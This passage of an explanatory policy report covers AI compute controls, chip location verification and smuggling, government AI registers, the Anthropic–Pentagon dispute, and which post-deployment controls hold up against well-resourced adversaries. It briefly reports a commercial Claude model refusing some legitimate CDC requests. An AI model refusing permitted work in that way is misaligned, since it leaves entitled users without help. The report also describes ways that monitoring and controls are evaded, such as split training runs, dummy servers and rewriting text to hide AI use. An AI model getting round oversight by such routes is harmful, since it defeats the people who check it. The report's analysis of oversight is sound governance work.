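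One large remaining gap is that, according to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two buyers of Nvidia chips that have Chinese parent companies. One of them changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li), but it had not become law by early December.

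### Asking a chip where it is

Instead of tracing paperwork, a government could require chips to help prove their own location. Brass and Aarne (2024) set out the most practical method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and this signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

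*d* = 300*t* / 2 kilometres

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 kilometres, which reaches as far as Beijing. The chip could still be in Johor on a slow network, so a slow reply doesn't prove that it was moved, but it does give an inspector a reason to visit.

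The method works even if the owner is dishonest, because an owner can delay a signal but can't make it arrive early. However, it depends on the key staying inside the chip, and on trusted servers being close enough for replies to arrive quickly. A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, in storage or in another country.

Nvidia has developed software that does something similar. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it, so smugglers presumably would not. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In early December 2026, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter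 AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia has objected strongly to any built-in means of disabling its chips, and compulsory tracking might also put off foreign buyers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked or switched off remotely.

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already offer attestation, which means they can produce a signed statement of their hardware and the low-level software they are running. Anyone can check the signature against Nvidia's records. A customer can use this to confirm that a cloud company is protecting the customer's data. A government could use it to check a developer's account of a training run, but only for the chips that the developer chose to present. The guarantee is also weaker when the machine's owner is the one being checked, because the owner has physical access to it. In 2025, researchers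 showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its processor's secret keys with equipment that cost under $1,000.

Metering is the furthest from use. A metered chip would count its own operations and sign the total, which would give regulators the independent check on training figures that Ansari found missing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also periodically record fingerprints of the weights, so that an inspector could later check a developer's account of its training. This would require new security features and an agreed system of inspections. The hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of older chips already in use would lack these features.

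### How many chips get through

The amount of smuggling shows how well the existing controls work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that people outside the smuggling trade can see little of it.

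Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind this estimate, so outsiders can't fully check it, but some of the supporting evidence is public. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent. A server sent from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure.

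Many of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China, so price is a better clue. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far more than ordinary ones cost. Customs statistics can't show which shipments had a licence, but they make it hard to believe that few AI servers reach China without one.

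Prosecutions confirm that chips are smuggled, but not how many. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, or half of Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for a year. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that they had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If this is true, even an inspector who counts the machines in person can be fooled, whereas a location check would have needed a reply from each real chip.

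The controls still make chips scarcer. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026, a price nobody would pay if chips crossed the border freely.

### Compute that nobody is counting

Compute controls are based on the assumption that a large model needs many chips in one place. Developers traditionally kept chips together because the chips exchange data after every training step. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind weakened this assumption in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small language models, eight groups did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion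 weights on up to 112 chips across three continents.

Those 112 chips are about a seventh of the new American threshold, and the model was far smaller than the leading ones of the time. Spreading a much larger run over dozens of rented sites would be slower and more complicated, and each extra supplier might report the customer. But a customer could split its work between suppliers that never compare records, and none of them would see an unusually large order. Customer checks would work better if suppliers reported large rentals to a single authority that could add them up.

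More efficient training methods pose a problem that develops more slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that takes 6,000 H200s today would need about 750 in two years, just under the American threshold. BIS could lower the threshold to keep up, but the lower threshold would cover many more ordinary businesses.

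Some chips are also outside American control. Chinese companies keep using those they have already bought or smuggled, and are buying more from domestic manufacturers. Rhodium Group finds that by 2030 China's own production would affect the compute gap between the two countries more than anything else. With strict American controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese companies if China's factories did badly, but only five times as much if they did well.

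American policy has also both allowed chip sales to China and restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow the sale of up to a million chips to China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in 2026. A million H200s is about 1,300 times the amount that now triggers a licence requirement when a data centre in Malaysia rents it to a Chinese company. The American government can count licensed exports, but once the chips are in China, it depends on Chinese companies to report who uses them.

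### The case for watching chips anyway

The case for compute controls doesn't depend on their stopping all smuggling. A company that has to smuggle chips pays more, waits longer and gets no help from the manufacturer when they break. It also struggles to build the huge, uniform clusters used for the largest training runs. Efficient methods help every company, so one with 12 times as many chips can still run 12 times as many experiments. After training, a developer with few chips can also serve fewer customers and run fewer agents.

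Some supporters of restricting China's access to chips think the case is stronger now. Rhodium Group describes the view of Anthropic and others that AI may soon be able to develop its own successors, and that the United States can risk slowing down for safety only if China slows down too. On this view, even a delay of a year or two would be very valuable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, because it competes with the Chinese developers that would lose chips.

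Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others reply that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner, and that the United States loses influence if Chinese companies stop depending on American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology found little sign that allowing sales had this benefit, because China's drive to replace American chips didn't appear to change. China may therefore become self-sufficient under either policy, in which case controls would still gain some time.

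The disagreement is about large developers and states, which need many thousands of chips. Someone who uses an open-weight model to write fraudulent emails may need only one chip, and a data centre's records would not distinguish that customer from a student.

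## Who can see and limit what governments do with AI?

Governments also use AI to process benefit claims, search intelligence files and plan military operations. Citizens can look up some civilian uses in public registers. To learn about military and intelligence uses, they depend on an official inspector, a leak or the company that supplied the model, and that company often sees less than its customers assume.

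### Public registers

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a register of AI used in government, with different rules about what belongs in it.

| Register | What it should list | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Each agency's uses of AI, with extra detail on "high-impact" ones that affect people's rights or safety | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies and national-security uses |
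| UK algorithmic transparency records | Central government tools that deal with the public or strongly influence decisions about them | National security; councils and police forces can choose whether to publish |
| EU database | High-risk systems under the AI Act, and public authorities' use of them | Military and national-security uses; the public can't see entries on policing, migration and borders |

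The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Estimates of growth differ because sources give different totals for 2024. Government Executive reports 1,757 uses that year, which makes the rise 105%, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports about 2,133, which makes it 69%. The lower figure probably comes from an early version of the 2024 list.

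NASA went from about 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase when measured from the higher 2024 figure. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, whether agencies were using more AI or just reporting it better. She said the increase was probably due to both, and also to NASA.

A "use" can be a tool for one small team or for 50,000 employees, so the total number of uses doesn't measure how much AI the government uses. Much everyday use isn't itemised. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), agencies must certify that uses of ordinary commercial software exist, but they don't have to list each one unless it is high-impact.

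Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact and so need extra safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial guide to the data, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although federal rules presume they are. Some of those decisions may be sensible, but each one frees the agency from extra work.

In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information in their inventories of AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that reporting has improved somewhat since then, but that some offices are still unsure what to report. Some agencies don't give each use a permanent number, so outsiders can't follow it from one year to the next.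 The inventories also leave out AI used by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

The British records contain more detail about each tool, including how it works, what data it uses and how staff check its results. But departments were slow to write them. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in 2024, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37% of 87 public bodies were already using AI. Not all of their tools need a record, but many bodies had more than one tool.

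The EU database doesn't yet have a full year of entries to count or audit, because most of the duties for the high-risk uses it covers don't apply until December 2027. Once it is working, a parent should be able to look up a system that scores school applications, but only the European Commission and certain national authorities will be able to see the entry for a system that police use to assess suspects.

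### Signs of AI in public documents

Registers contain only what agencies report. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried to measure government use without the agencies' help by looking for AI-written text in official publications. They collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources, such as ministry briefings, a military newspaper and an army journal, with up to 100 per source for each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages and estimated the share that AI had written.

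The 2021 documents were a test for false alarms, since chatbots were not yet in general use, and Pangram flagged almost nothing in them. In the 2026 documents, it flagged an average of 7% of the text from Chinese sources and 5% from American ones. The margins of error overlap heavily (2 to 12% and 1 to 11%), so the study doesn't show that Chinese officials use AI more. Four of the ten sources had a statistically significant signal.

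| Source | Average share of text flagged in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 8% | 0–20% |

The two Chinese bodies help to make AI policy, whereas the signs of AI writing in American publications came from essays and research news. Pangram found no sign of AI in publications from the White House science office, but the sample included only five from 2026. Even if AI had helped to write 45% of that office's publications, a random sample of five would have a 5% chance of including none of those.

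The old documents can't show how much AI text the detector misses. Pangram has had little independent testing in Chinese, and the company helped fund the study. An average of 10% could mean that AI wrote one essay in ten or a few sentences in every essay. Officers and researchers write for *Military Review*, so their habits may not reflect how the Army makes decisions.

A journalist can use the method without anyone's permission, even on the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventories. However, it can't detect AI in secret documents, or in work that produces no public text, such as sorting satellite images or choosing targets. Officials can also rewrite text to hide their use of AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest treating a rising score as a reason to look more closely, for example at purchasing records.

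### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier may be better placed than a journalist to know how a government uses its model. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested what a supplier can see and what it can refuse. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute.

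American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a person deciding to.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency could use AI to combine millions of separate records into a profile of each person, which would once have taken too many staff.

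On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed the company about a new contract and said they were "very close".

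### What Anthropic could see and change

A provider that hosts its own model can usually read its customers' requests, but Anthropic handed its model over to the Pentagon. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it before use. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not then read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

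The Californian court therefore called the limits "purely contractual". If an analyst used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it, and in practice it would depend on the Pentagon to report its own breach.

Even asking how its technology was used carried a risk for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working when the military needed it.

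Anthropic has some influence through training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A model trained to refuse such requests can also refuse them on a network its developer can't see.

But training would be a crude way to enforce the two limits, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A request to match names against phone records may look the same whether it is part of a lawful investigation of one suspect or the surveillance of a whole city.

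### Two rulings on two laws

On 27 August, the Californian court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The court also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. By then, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

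The second designation went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Two of the three judges upheld it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that restrictions trained into Claude could count as such manipulation, even if Anthropic's intentions were good.

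Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, she thought the law targeted subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand.

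The rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He notes that since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

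### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The parts that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the clauses on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and that staff with security clearance would be involved.

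In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let its AI be used on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly said that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

OpenAI accepted weaker contractual limits than Anthropic wanted, but described more technical control than Anthropic had. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a direct competitor, but the public can't check how the protections work on a classified network.

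The appeals ruling could also cause trouble for OpenAI. If its safety software can block a request during an operation, OpenAI has a more direct way to "deny" the Pentagon the use of a product than Anthropic did. The Pentagon seems untroubled by this for now, but that could change if OpenAI refused a future demand.

### Who should be able to say no?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold or alter a technology the military relies on. It also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable to the president and the public, whereas voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither argument against supplier control depends on Anthropic's motives.

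A military that depends on one model faces a real risk. If a new version of Claude refused to help plan a supply convoy, soldiers might find out only when they needed the plan. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But every supplier's models have this problem. It is a good reason to test new versions and keep a second supplier, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic, the one company that stated its limits openly.

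The argument for supplier control is that a limit does little if nobody can check or enforce it. Terms that allow "all lawful uses" leave the government's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and the people affected may never learn enough to challenge those decisions. A company that can see breaches and withdraw its model has some power to stop them. But it would also have to read military secrets, and its executives would make decisions that affect a war.

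Refusing to sell is easier to defend than interfering with a model already in use. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, as the California court said, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the law blog Notice & Comment, notes that the Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used security law rather than going through ordinary procurement channels. Punishing a refusal so severely will probably make other suppliers more reluctant to set limits or ask awkward questions.

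The contract could instead assign the checking to an inspector who has a security clearance and works for neither party. Claude Gov's risk scores are already on the government's side of the network. The inspector could read them and the prompts behind the worst scores without giving Anthropic any secrets or any power to stop an operation.

### Inspectors, courts and leaks

Several institutions can already examine what a government does, but their powers differ.

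| Overseer | What it can compel | A documented result |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Testimony, documents and conditions on spending | Congress's auditors found gaps in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories |
| Inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) | The agency's own records, including many secret ones | In 2023, the homeland security watchdog found that three agencies had broken privacy rules when using phone-location data they had bought |
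| Court | Evidence from the parties, and an end to unlawful practices | In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for predicting welfare fraud |
| Procurement rules | Tests and contract terms | In January 2026, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| Whistleblower | Nothing | In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended this in 2015 |

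Legislatures have the widest powers but depend on what officials tell them. One of the laws used against Anthropic requires the Pentagon to explain each designation to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters did not describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and Congress did not ask for more information.

Inspectors general are better placed to examine secret uses of AI, because they work inside the government and can have the necessary clearances. They don't have to wait for a supplier to notice a breach. But their independence depends on the president. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

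Procurement rules can require a supplier to keep logs for inspectors, or an agency to test a model before using it. But the government writes these rules, so it can also use them to remove limits, as Hegseth did.

Courts can stop a government programme, but only if someone with a right to sue knows about it. Anthropic received a letter saying that the Pentagon had excluded it, but people under secret surveillance are not notified. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. After Snowden's leak, other plaintiffs could show that the government had collected their phone records, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that collection unlawful.

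Insiders have also revealed military uses of AI that registers and text detectors would have missed. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said officers often spent only about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders have no logs they could use to check either account.

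## Which controls still work when much use is unseen?

Much AI use will stay out of sight, whether on a secret military network, on a private computer or among millions of ordinary conversations. Some controls still reduce harm because the user depends on something that somebody else runs. Others protect the likely victim without monitoring AI.

### Twenty mechanisms, twelve kinds of adversary

In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models after training. He first asked how ready each one is.

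| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Usage caps |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Attestation that a stated model produced an answer |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof of the same thing |
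| Speculative | Nobody has built it | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses, as a regulatory tool |

Fifteen mechanisms therefore build on technology already in commercial use. That is a low bar, because a company can use a technology every day even if it isn't reliable enough for a regulator. For example, several providers offer tools that test a model and report the results. Ansari counts this mechanism as deployable, but no provider cryptographically signs the results, so a regulator has to trust whoever ran the test.

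He then judged each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of the four positions (developer, deployer, user and modifier) and three levels of resources. His possible judgments were adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. The table counts how many of the twenty mechanisms he judged adequate against each kind of adversary.

| Position | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources (a state) |
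|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Modifier | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers for developers and modifiers are low partly because many of the mechanisms don't apply to them. A usage cap, for example, doesn't affect how a developer trained its model. The fall among deployers is more worrying. All seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate against a deployer with few resources, but none is adequate against one with more resources, which can run a model on its own machines.

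Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a state that runs its own systems, and rates three as partial: attestation, signed records of an agent's actions, and usage caps. Ansari counts caps as partial because a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That looks generous, since a state with enough chips and an open-weight model would not need one.

The three mechanisms that are adequate against a state-level user are counting tokens, counting reasoning tokens separately, and signing agents' actions. These mechanisms record use but don't block it. A provider could have an accurate bill and a genuine record of what a customer did with its model without knowing that the customer was an intelligence service.

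These counts are one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With so few mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the grid of adversaries.

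Ansari relied mostly on four companies' own documents, which he searched for particular features and did not read in full. Where companies' versions of a mechanism differ, he usually rated the strongest version, although someone planning misuse can choose the provider with the weakest. The general pattern, that controls work less well against people with more resources, is more trustworthy than any single number.

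### Why some controls last

A filter on the host's machines still works after someone retrains the model, because it is a separate program. Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against someone moderately skilled at modifying models, but he scores each mechanism as a whole, including the parts inside the model. He notes that the external parts can survive, so his ratings are probably too low for those parts.

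Hosts can also add their own filters. When customers use Claude through Google's cloud, Google checks the images they send for suspected child sexual abuse, in addition to Anthropic's checks. Google's filter doesn't cover text or the model's answers, and no host can filter an altered model running on someone's own computer. A watermark built into open weights is easier to lose than an external filter because it is inside the model.

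Suspending an account works when the user needs continued access to the model. A gang that needs a hosted model every day to run its scams loses time and money each time the provider closes its account. Suspension comes too late to stop someone who wanted a single set of instructions and already has it.

Usage caps have a similar limit. They slow down a fraudster who wants 50,000 personalised emails, even if nobody monitors the content, but a cap low enough to stop someone from asking ten dangerous questions would make the service useless to everyone else. Distillers are especially vulnerable to bans and caps because they need millions of answers.

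Signed records last because nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, however well they understand the model. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning, and Google also signs the model's requests to use tools. If a customer's software alters the signed text and sends it back, the provider can detect the change. For now, these signatures mainly let the provider check its own records. To confirm what an agent had done, a court or shop would need signatures that outsiders can verify, which no major provider offers yet. Chip-level attestation also relies on secret keys, and a state might be able to steal the keys for either system.

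### How much detection is enough?

A control doesn't have to catch everyone to change what people do. In the simplest model of deterrence, someone gives up a plan if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that they will have to pay a penalty, *L* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what they expect to gain. Suppose a marketing firm could earn $40,000 by having a chatbot write fake reviews, and the penalty is $100,000. The firm should drop the plan if it thinks *p* is above 40%. If all it can lose is an account that cost $10 to set up, even certain detection won't deter it.

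To penalise a firm, a regulator has to notice the reviews, trace them to the firm and win its case. If the chances of success at each step are 50%, 40% and 50%, *p* is 10%, and the penalty would have to exceed $400,000. For a firm in a country that won't cooperate, *p* may be close to zero however good the detection is.

Several weak checks can add up to a useful one. Suppose the chatbot's host catches 30% of such schemes, the review site catches 20% and a payment company catches 10%. If the checks are independent, the share of schemes that gets past all three is

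0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50

so together they catch about 50%.

Much of this gain disappears if all three checks use the host's logs. Suppose half of the schemes use other models and never appear in those logs. To catch 30%, 20% and 10% of all schemes, the checks must catch 60%, 40% and 20% of the logged ones. If the checks are independent within the logs, together they would catch 81% of the logged schemes, or 40% of all schemes. If all three flag the same obvious cases, they would catch 30% of all schemes.

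| How the checks are related | Schemes caught | Schemes caught if the host stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, run by three organisations | 50% | 28% |
| All use the host's logs, which cover half of the schemes | 40% | 0% |
| All use the host's logs and flag the same cases | 30% | 0% |

The last column matters most for AI because so many proposed controls depend on an honest host. If the host is dishonest, a second classifier on the same logs fails along with the first. A bank that notices an odd payment is more valuable, even if it catches fewer cases, because it doesn't depend on the AI company.

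Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters crime much better than longer sentences do. The formula misses this difference, because in it doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of receiving it. It is also of little use for predicting the behaviour of people who don't weigh risks against benefits, such as someone planning a mass killing who expects to die, or a state's hackers who expect to be promoted for their work.

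### Security at the target

An organisation can make itself harder to attack without knowing which model the attacker uses. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected system that a human attacker might have missed for years. For now, their searches also generate so much activity that defenders can spot them easily.

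The agency based this judgement on the attacks it knows about. Attacks that victims haven't noticed may be harder to prevent. Some further evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for organisations with five basic protections, such as installing security updates promptly and limiting who can use administrator accounts. According to the British government, organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to apply.

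Good practice is also becoming more work. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. AI helps people find and fix flaws faster, but a small hospital still has to install the fixes. The November finding may not hold for long, either. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in early December, warns that progress in the best models changes the risk for all organisations.

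The same approach works against fraud. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of colleagues. If staff had to confirm every large payment by calling a number they already had, the quality of the fake would matter much less. Such rules cost little to try, but nobody seems to have measured how much AI fraud they prevent.

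### Screening DNA orders

Some experts fear that AI will help people make dangerous viruses. Someone following an AI model's instructions still needs physical materials, often including synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from specialist companies or make on benchtop machines. A DNA supplier can check the order and the customer without knowing whether the customer used AI.

For years, US suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the US government published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Those suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

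The US DNA screening policy doesn't cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap and that the legal text already exists. The policy also covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work at short notice, and Drew Endy, a Stanford University researcher quoted by 王, says it is uncertain whether the funding will arrive.

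Screening could still spread beyond American grant holders. A supplier that has built a screening system for some customers may find it simplest to use it for all. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that, even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Attacks with engineered viruses are too rare to measure whether screening prevents them, but researchers can measure whether suppliers recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, has set targets for 2030 that suppliers have yet to meet. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should pass such tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

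### Reporting incidents

When monitoring misses something, the harm may still come to light afterwards. Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell a regulator about accidents so that others can learn from them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

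These AI rules are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, but older rules in other fields offer some evidence. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2011 that American state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches had cut identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues reviewed 462 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects, and found that the evidence included reports of individual patients in about seven in ten cases. A regulator can take a drug off the market after such reports, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

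Ansari draws two lessons from medicine and aviation. Drug regulators collect reports of problems themselves, so doctors and patients don't have to rely on the manufacturer to pass them on. Aviation separates reporting from blame and gives investigations to a body separate from both the airlines and their regulator. For example, American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

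An AI company has more reason to hide incidents than a pilot does. If every report could become evidence in a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to define "incident" as narrowly as possible. Barring the reports from use in court, while leaving victims free to sue with other evidence, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Making companies pay for harm

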